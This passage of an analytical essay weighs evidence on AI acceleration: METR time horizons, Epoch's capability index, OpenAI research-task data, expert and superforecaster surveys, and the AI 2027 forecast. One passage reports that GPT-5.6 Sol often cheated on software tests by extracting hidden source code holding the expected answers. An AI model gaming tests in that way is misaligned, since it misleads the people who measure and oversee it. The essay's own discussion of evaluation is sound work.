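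Part of the speed-up could come from using human time as the scale for difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models went from about 4 minutes in March 2023 to about 40 in December 2024, mostly within that easier range. This would inflate any growth rate measured from 2023 or 2024, but it can't explain the growth after December 2024, because the best models were already past that range.

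By early 2026 the tests also had few tasks hard enough for the newest models. Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In April, Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

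GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives the results under three scoring rules. The result was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, which is METR's usual rule, 71 hours when it was discarded, and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. METR (2026) considered none of these a robust measurement.

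On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. So the exponential trend continued on harder tests.

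The new version also includes work that needs judgement, and AI did badly on it. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Extending the software curve to predict when AI will choose its own research directions means applying it to a kind of work it has never covered.

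Past extrapolations of the time-horizon trend have been both too low and too high. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her own median to 24 hours, still well below a working week, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). But the super-exponential line in *AI 2027* put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, as a commenter noted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), while Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes.

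### An infinite time horizon

A simple model illustrates Ord's warning that an infinite time horizon would mean only that an AI is perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test. Suppose an AI has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each hour of a task. If its failure rate is 10% an hour, its 50% time horizon is about 7 hours. At 1% the horizon is 69 hours, at 0.1% it is 690, and at zero it is infinite. Across that range, the AI's success rate on a one-hour task rises from about 90% to 100%.

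The time horizon on METR's chart can therefore grow super-exponentially without any feedback loop, even if reliability improves by a constant amount each year. If the failure rate falls by two percentage points a year, from 10% to zero, the horizon rises from 7 hours to 9, 12, 17 and 35, and then becomes infinite in the fifth year.

Real models don't fail at an exactly constant rate. If Opus 4.5 did, its 50% time horizon would imply an 80% time horizon of 93 minutes, rather than the measured 27. Still, METR's original paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, so Ord's warning applies to most of what the curve shows.

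### Real research tasks

OpenAI's own data can be used to check whether the trend carries over to real research. In *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, the company estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own.

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 11 points. If the next doubling lowered it by the same amount, agents would have completed about 24% of tasks lasting 8 to 16 hours, close to their success rate in March on tasks a quarter as long. The length of task they could complete at that rate would then have doubled twice in seven months, or once every three and a half months, which is close to METR's latest figure. This calculation is rough, and researchers may have changed which tasks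 they gave to agents.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads OpenAI's data very differently. He finds that, at 80% success, AI can do tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These task lengths are 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates based on METR's curve, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than those estimates from June to October.

Both readings can be right, because they concern different tasks. The 80% figure depends on how often agents fail at short jobs, and those failures have been hard to reduce. The table shows agents getting much better at long jobs that they still fail more than half the time.

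Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A single curve for "research tasks" averages over these differences, so it would rise if researchers simply gave agents more monitoring to do.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI combines many benchmarks, so it is a broader measure than the time horizon. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. A later calculation with data up to September 2026 gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The ECI trend therefore bends once, in 2024, and is nearly straight afterwards.

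This matches the time horizon better than it seems to. By the rule of thumb that Naam used, in which five ECI points double the time horizon, 15 points a year means a doubling every four months. A straight line on one chart is an exponential curve on the other, and super-exponential growth in the time horizon would appear as an ECI line that bends upwards again.

It is unclear whether either scale measures ability itself. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about acceleration need a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as with degrees of temperature, and that AI capability has no such scale. Even the ranking of models depends on the mix of tests. GPT-6 Astra leads the overall index with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. But on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads with 167 to Astra's 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra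 leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The software score is probably more relevant to recursive self-improvement.

One company's curve has bent upwards recently. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 comes from Anthropic's version of the index, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Other curves fit the same points:

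- With public models only, a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by the old rate of progress fits quite well. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.
- dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matches the data.
- The earlier rate may have been unusually low, a possibility that METR itself raises, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The later rate would then look faster by comparison.

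Naam adds that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals, which would explain why the best score in the industry has stayed on a straight line. He also reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano trace much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in staff, data or experiments.

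### What would show that a trend has broken

The rival curves for Anthropic predict different gains over the next year. The company's index has been rising at 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before. If there was only a jump, it should gain about 15 points. With dprkay's steeper slope it should gain about 25, and with METR's about 29. One year of data could easily distinguish the first prediction from the other two, but probably couldn't distinguish 25 from 29.

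At 14 points a year, the industry's best ECI score would rise from 166 in September 2026 to about 180 a year later. If growth returned to its pre-2024 pace, the score would reach about 174. A score near 190 would be good evidence that growth had sped up again, provided Epoch AI hadn't changed the mix of benchmarks. If the time horizon was 40 hours when Astra came out in September and doubles every 3.6 months, it should pass 160 hours by around April 2027.

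A single release is too little to judge by. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the estimated time horizon of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the interval around its estimate was wide enough to include no improvement. It is safer to compare growth over successive periods of about a year, using the same tests and more than one success rate. The growth rate should be checked as well as the level, because population stayed ahead of the projected curve for about fifteen years after its growth had fallen behind.

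## Weighing the forecasts of experts and crowds

Many forecasters combine trends with their own judgement, which lets them allow for things that no past data contain. But the forecasts that get the most attention are dates for human-level AI, which don't settle whether an explosion will follow. One researcher might expect AI to match people in 2030 and then improve at today's pace. Another might not expect it to do so until 2060, but think that a decade of progress would then take a few months. The only forecasts that bear directly on the claim are those of how fast AI will improve once it matches people.

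### Forecasts of faster progress

The most precise question of this kind comes from a small pilot study, METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025). METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, questioned eight people who knew about AI or had experience forecasting it, and ten "superforecasters". Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament or by doing very well on a public forecasting site, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

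The participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. That would require progress to be three times as fast. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

The deadline is demanding, because the two years have to begin by January 2027. METR has since found that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. If progress in 2027 were 1.9 times the earlier pace, progress in 2028 would have to be 4.1 times that pace for the two years to total six years' progress. This comparison is rough, because the 1.9 figure comes from a different measure and a different starting period. The question also includes growth in hardware, so a yes would not prove that the acceleration was self-sustaining. Both groups, however,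 thought a large speed-up in physical compute unlikely.

Participants then assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median forecast barely changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would reach this ability in time. A superforecaster with exactly these views could not have given AI more than a 44% chance of reaching it, because 18% of 44% is already 8%. Even under this assumption, both groups thought a threefold acceleration before 2029 was unlikely. When they assumed instead that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought the acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

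None of these percentages deserves much weight by itself. The median of eight answers is the midpoint of the fourth and fifth, so replacing one person could change it considerably. METR calls the results suggestive and warns that participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. Experts and superforecasters also disagreed about what an acceleration would do. The experts' median was above 18% for every extreme event in the study, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

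### What AI researchers think of the argument

AI Impacts asked a much larger group of researchers a vaguer question. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) drew on authors who had published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, answered at least one question. Some were shown a version of the intelligence-explosion argument, which supposes that AI does nearly all research and development and concludes that the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. In this survey, 299 researchers estimated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the answers to the same question from 2022 and 2016.

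| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| About even (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |

The median answer was "about even" every time. With 299 answers, chance alone can move each figure by about five percentage points, so most of the changes in the table mean little. Yet between 2022 and 2023, researchers brought their date for human-level AI forward by 13 years. They seem to have changed their minds in the year ChatGPT became popular about when AI would match people, but not about whether an explosion would follow.

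The word "could" makes the answers hard to interpret. A researcher who considers a tenfold acceleration possible but improbable might still call the argument broadly correct. AI Impacts also asked other respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then estimated the chance that technological improvement would become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten. The median estimate was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conclude in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but assigned it a substantial probability.

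Even the two-year question isn't quite about a software explosion, which would begin when AI takes over AI research. That could happen long before machines can do every task, and the fastest progress might be over by the time they can. Faster AI research also wouldn't necessarily make drug trials or bridge-building ten times as fast. The 2023 respondents expected full automation of the AI researcher's job to come later than high-level machine intelligence, even though such intelligence could by definition already do that job. They also skipped a question about their own occupation more often than any other.

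In 2022, AI Impacts asked some less noticed questions that bear on the feedback loop. The median respondent thought that halving research effort over the previous decade would have cut progress by 25%. If progress follows a power law in research effort, the exponent is about 0.4, so ten times the effort would yield only 2.6 times the progress. Asked to suppose that the cost of computing had fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold, the median respondent estimated 60% less progress. The same calculation gives computing an exponent of 0.66, almost exactly the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill took from research spending.

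That agreement may be a coincidence. Respondents had no set unit for measuring progress, and cheaper computing helps with training as well as experiments. Grace and colleagues saw so many answers of 0% and 100% in the 2023 version that they suspect some people misunderstood the questions. Still, the answers suggest that researchers thought cheaper computing had contributed more to progress than additional researchers had. That is a reason to doubt predictions of an explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

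### An insider's 60% and the newest survey

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also worked on the September paper by Chan and colleagues, has made one of the boldest forecasts. According to The Decoder, in May 2026 he put the chance that an AI will build its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. Clark can see unreleased models, but his company benefits if people believe its technology will soon be extremely powerful.

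Clark's 60% is for full automation. A forecast of an explosion requires multiplying it by the chance that progress would then keep accelerating, which gives 30% if that chance is one in two and 12% if it is one in five. Clark's figure therefore contradicts the experts in METR's pilot less sharply than it appears to.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with coding, then handles parts of a research project, and finally runs whole projects. They agreed that recursive improvement was possible but not on when it might come. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

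The study can't establish how common these views are. The team invited 182 people. It found seven of the 25 interviewees by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and another ten through personal contacts, including some from an AI safety programme. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion as a self-sustaining process that produces "exponential growth in AI capabilities". Capabilities already grow exponentially on some measures, so accepting that definition doesn't commit anyone to a rising growth rate.

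The website Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 26.2% thought AI could already improve itself recursively, with each version helping to make a better one with little human help. A further 21.4% expected this within two years and 35% in three to 25 years, while 2.9% said it would never happen. Because the researchers disagreed about whether AI can already do this, they probably meant different things by it, which makes their dates hard to compare. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% of the researchers surveyed thought superintelligence would need a technological breakthrough.

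### Why the dates for human-level AI differ

Forecast dates for human-level AI are still useful as indirect evidence, since they suggest when machines might be able to take over research. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the latest AI Impacts survey ran in December 2024 but came out only in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results of an April and May 2026 survey of the institute's own panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, policy experts and staff of leading AI companies. The table also includes Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts.

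| Forecasters | Event | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |
| Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
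| Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |

The first two rows describe nearly the same achievement, because an occupation consists of tasks, yet their forecasts are 56 years apart. The gap has exceeded half a century in all four surveys. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain it, but noted that the researchers who estimated when all occupations would be automated had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Perhaps thinking about specific jobs made full automation seem further away.

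A smaller change of wording also affects the forecasts. In 2023, half of the respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and their answers averaged 17 years away. The other half gave the chance for fixed dates, and their answers implied 34 years. Suppose a researcher gives 10% for ten years, 20% for twenty and 35% for forty. She hasn't named a date for a 50% chance, so the analysts have to fit a curve and extend it beyond her answers. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining these curves both require judgement.

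The institute's median date of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree on the arrival of artificial general intelligence before 2100. Its experts gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. Their conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median at roughly 2057. AI could also automate AI research without meeting the institute's high standard, which requires it to outperform all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

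Published forecasts sometimes misstate what the experts estimated. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that panellists had instead estimated the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. A panellist who was 95% sure that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute revised its report after this criticism, according to an update to its *Introducing LEAP*.

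AI Impacts believes its survey sample contains too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. Those researchers see the newest models first. The December 2024 answers also predate Claude Code and everything METR has measured at Anthropic.

### AI 2027 as a worked example

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. Its scenario runs through four milestones:

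1. A superhuman coder can do the programming of the best engineers at an AI company, only faster and more cheaply.
2. A superhuman AI researcher can do all AI research as well as the best people.
3. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better than any person at AI research.
4. Artificial superintelligence is far better than people at every intellectual task.

The scenario assumes that, at these milestones, research with AI is 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 times as fast as research by people alone. In the scenario, all four milestones arrive between March and December 2027.

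The schedule depends heavily on those speed-ups. If people working alone would need four years to get from the first milestone to the second, working five times as fast would cut this to less than ten months. Working 1.5 times as fast would cut it only to two years and eight months, and every later milestone would be delayed too. The first milestone's date is also highly uncertain. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) includes two forecasts that co-author Eli Lifland made in April 2025 using different methods. One gave a median of 2027, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039, and the other gave a median of 2028, with an interval extending beyond 2050. A month later, a revision of the first method moved its median to 2029 and the end of its interval to 2052.

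The blogger titotal criticised the method for its choice of curve. One version assumed that METR's time horizon would take 4.5 months to double and that each later doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 45 months. If a superhuman coder is ten doublings away, it arrives in about 29 months. If today's AI were a million times worse, so that the coder was 30 doublings away, it would still arrive in 43 months. This version's result therefore comes mostly from the assumed curve and barely depends on how good AI is now. The authors gave this version only part of the weight. Their reason for assuming faster doublings was that the skills needed for a month-long task may be nearly enough for a year-long one.

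*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that improvements to its model delayed the median forecast for full automation of coding by roughly three to five years between April and December 2025. These changes had a larger effect than the new evidence about AI. Published intervals for AI timelines are therefore probably too narrow if they don't allow for errors in the model behind them.

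Much of the remaining uncertainty is about how much AI already speeds up coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), from the same group, uses a simpler method that assumes the extra coding speed from AI grows exponentially until AI can do all the coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that AI now makes coding 2 times as fast, and treated 1.04 times as something like a lower bound. The extra speed is 100% in the first case and 4% in the second, a 25-fold difference, or about 4.6 doublings. If the extra speed doubles every six months, using the lower figure moves the forecast for full automation of coding back by more than two years. The group also assumes that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a pause or a new law could delay the date without proving the model wrong.

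The AI 2027 team compared its scenario with events and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. The scenario puts the first superhuman coder 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the coder would take 35 months and arrive in spring 2028. At 75%, it would arrive in autumn 2027. That is quite a good result so far for a detailed forecast of a fast-moving field, but it covers only the period in which people still did most of the research. The claim that research will run 25 times as fast, and soon afterwards 2,000 times, remains untested.

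### How good have forecasters been?

Early predictions of human-level AI were far too optimistic. In his original paper, Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, expected machines to be capable of any work a man could do within twenty years. Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake, expecting AI to advance more slowly than it has.

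Benchmarks provide the clearest evidence because their results arrive soon enough to check forecasts against. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In spring 2026, the institute's panel predicted when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time in METR's tests. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for members of the public. METR had already measured about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Getting from three hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, or about five months at METR's latest rate and ten months at the slower rate from before 2025. All three median dates therefore look too late, though the superforecasters' is the closest to these estimates.

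AI researchers' dates for high-level machine intelligence have also moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060, 2047 and then 2042. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to guess the direction of their next revision, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that forecasters are reacting too slowly to new evidence. The pattern is weaker than it looks, though, because each survey reached a different group of people and the date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. Researchers also moved 15 of 18 narrower milestones later between 2016 and 2023, and three earlier.

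Other forecasts have moved both earlier and later. The Metaculus median for general AI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. By July 2026 it was October 2032, if the figures are for the same question. Subtracting a few years is not enough to correct such forecasts. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050. The latest AI Impacts survey gives a similar date, 2042. But Müller and Bostrom's definition required AI to handle only most professions, so today's researchers expect a harder achievement at about the same date.

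### What a record can show about an unprecedented event

These forecasting records mostly concern progress that people made with growing staff and computing power. Forecasters who underestimated that progress may also be expecting AI to take over research later than it will, so it is reasonable to move their dates somewhat earlier. Their mistake doesn't show that they have underestimated the chance of an intelligence explosion, because that depends on how much each improvement made by AI helps with the next, which nobody has a record of predicting.

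Waiting for the outcome won't help much either. If 2029 arrives without the threefold acceleration considered in METR's pilot, that result will favour the superforecasters by only 1.15 to 1, because they gave it a 92% chance and the experts gave it 80%. If the acceleration does happen, it will favour the experts by 2.5 to 1, which is stronger evidence but still far from proof that they are better forecasters.

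Forecasters could learn more from smaller questions about the feedback loop. They could predict, for example, how much faster a laboratory's algorithms will improve after the laboratory switches to a more capable model, or how much more research it will produce by running twice as many AI agents on the same chips. The answers would arrive within months, and many separate results could show which forecasters understand the loop. Scoring the forecasts would require the laboratories' private data.
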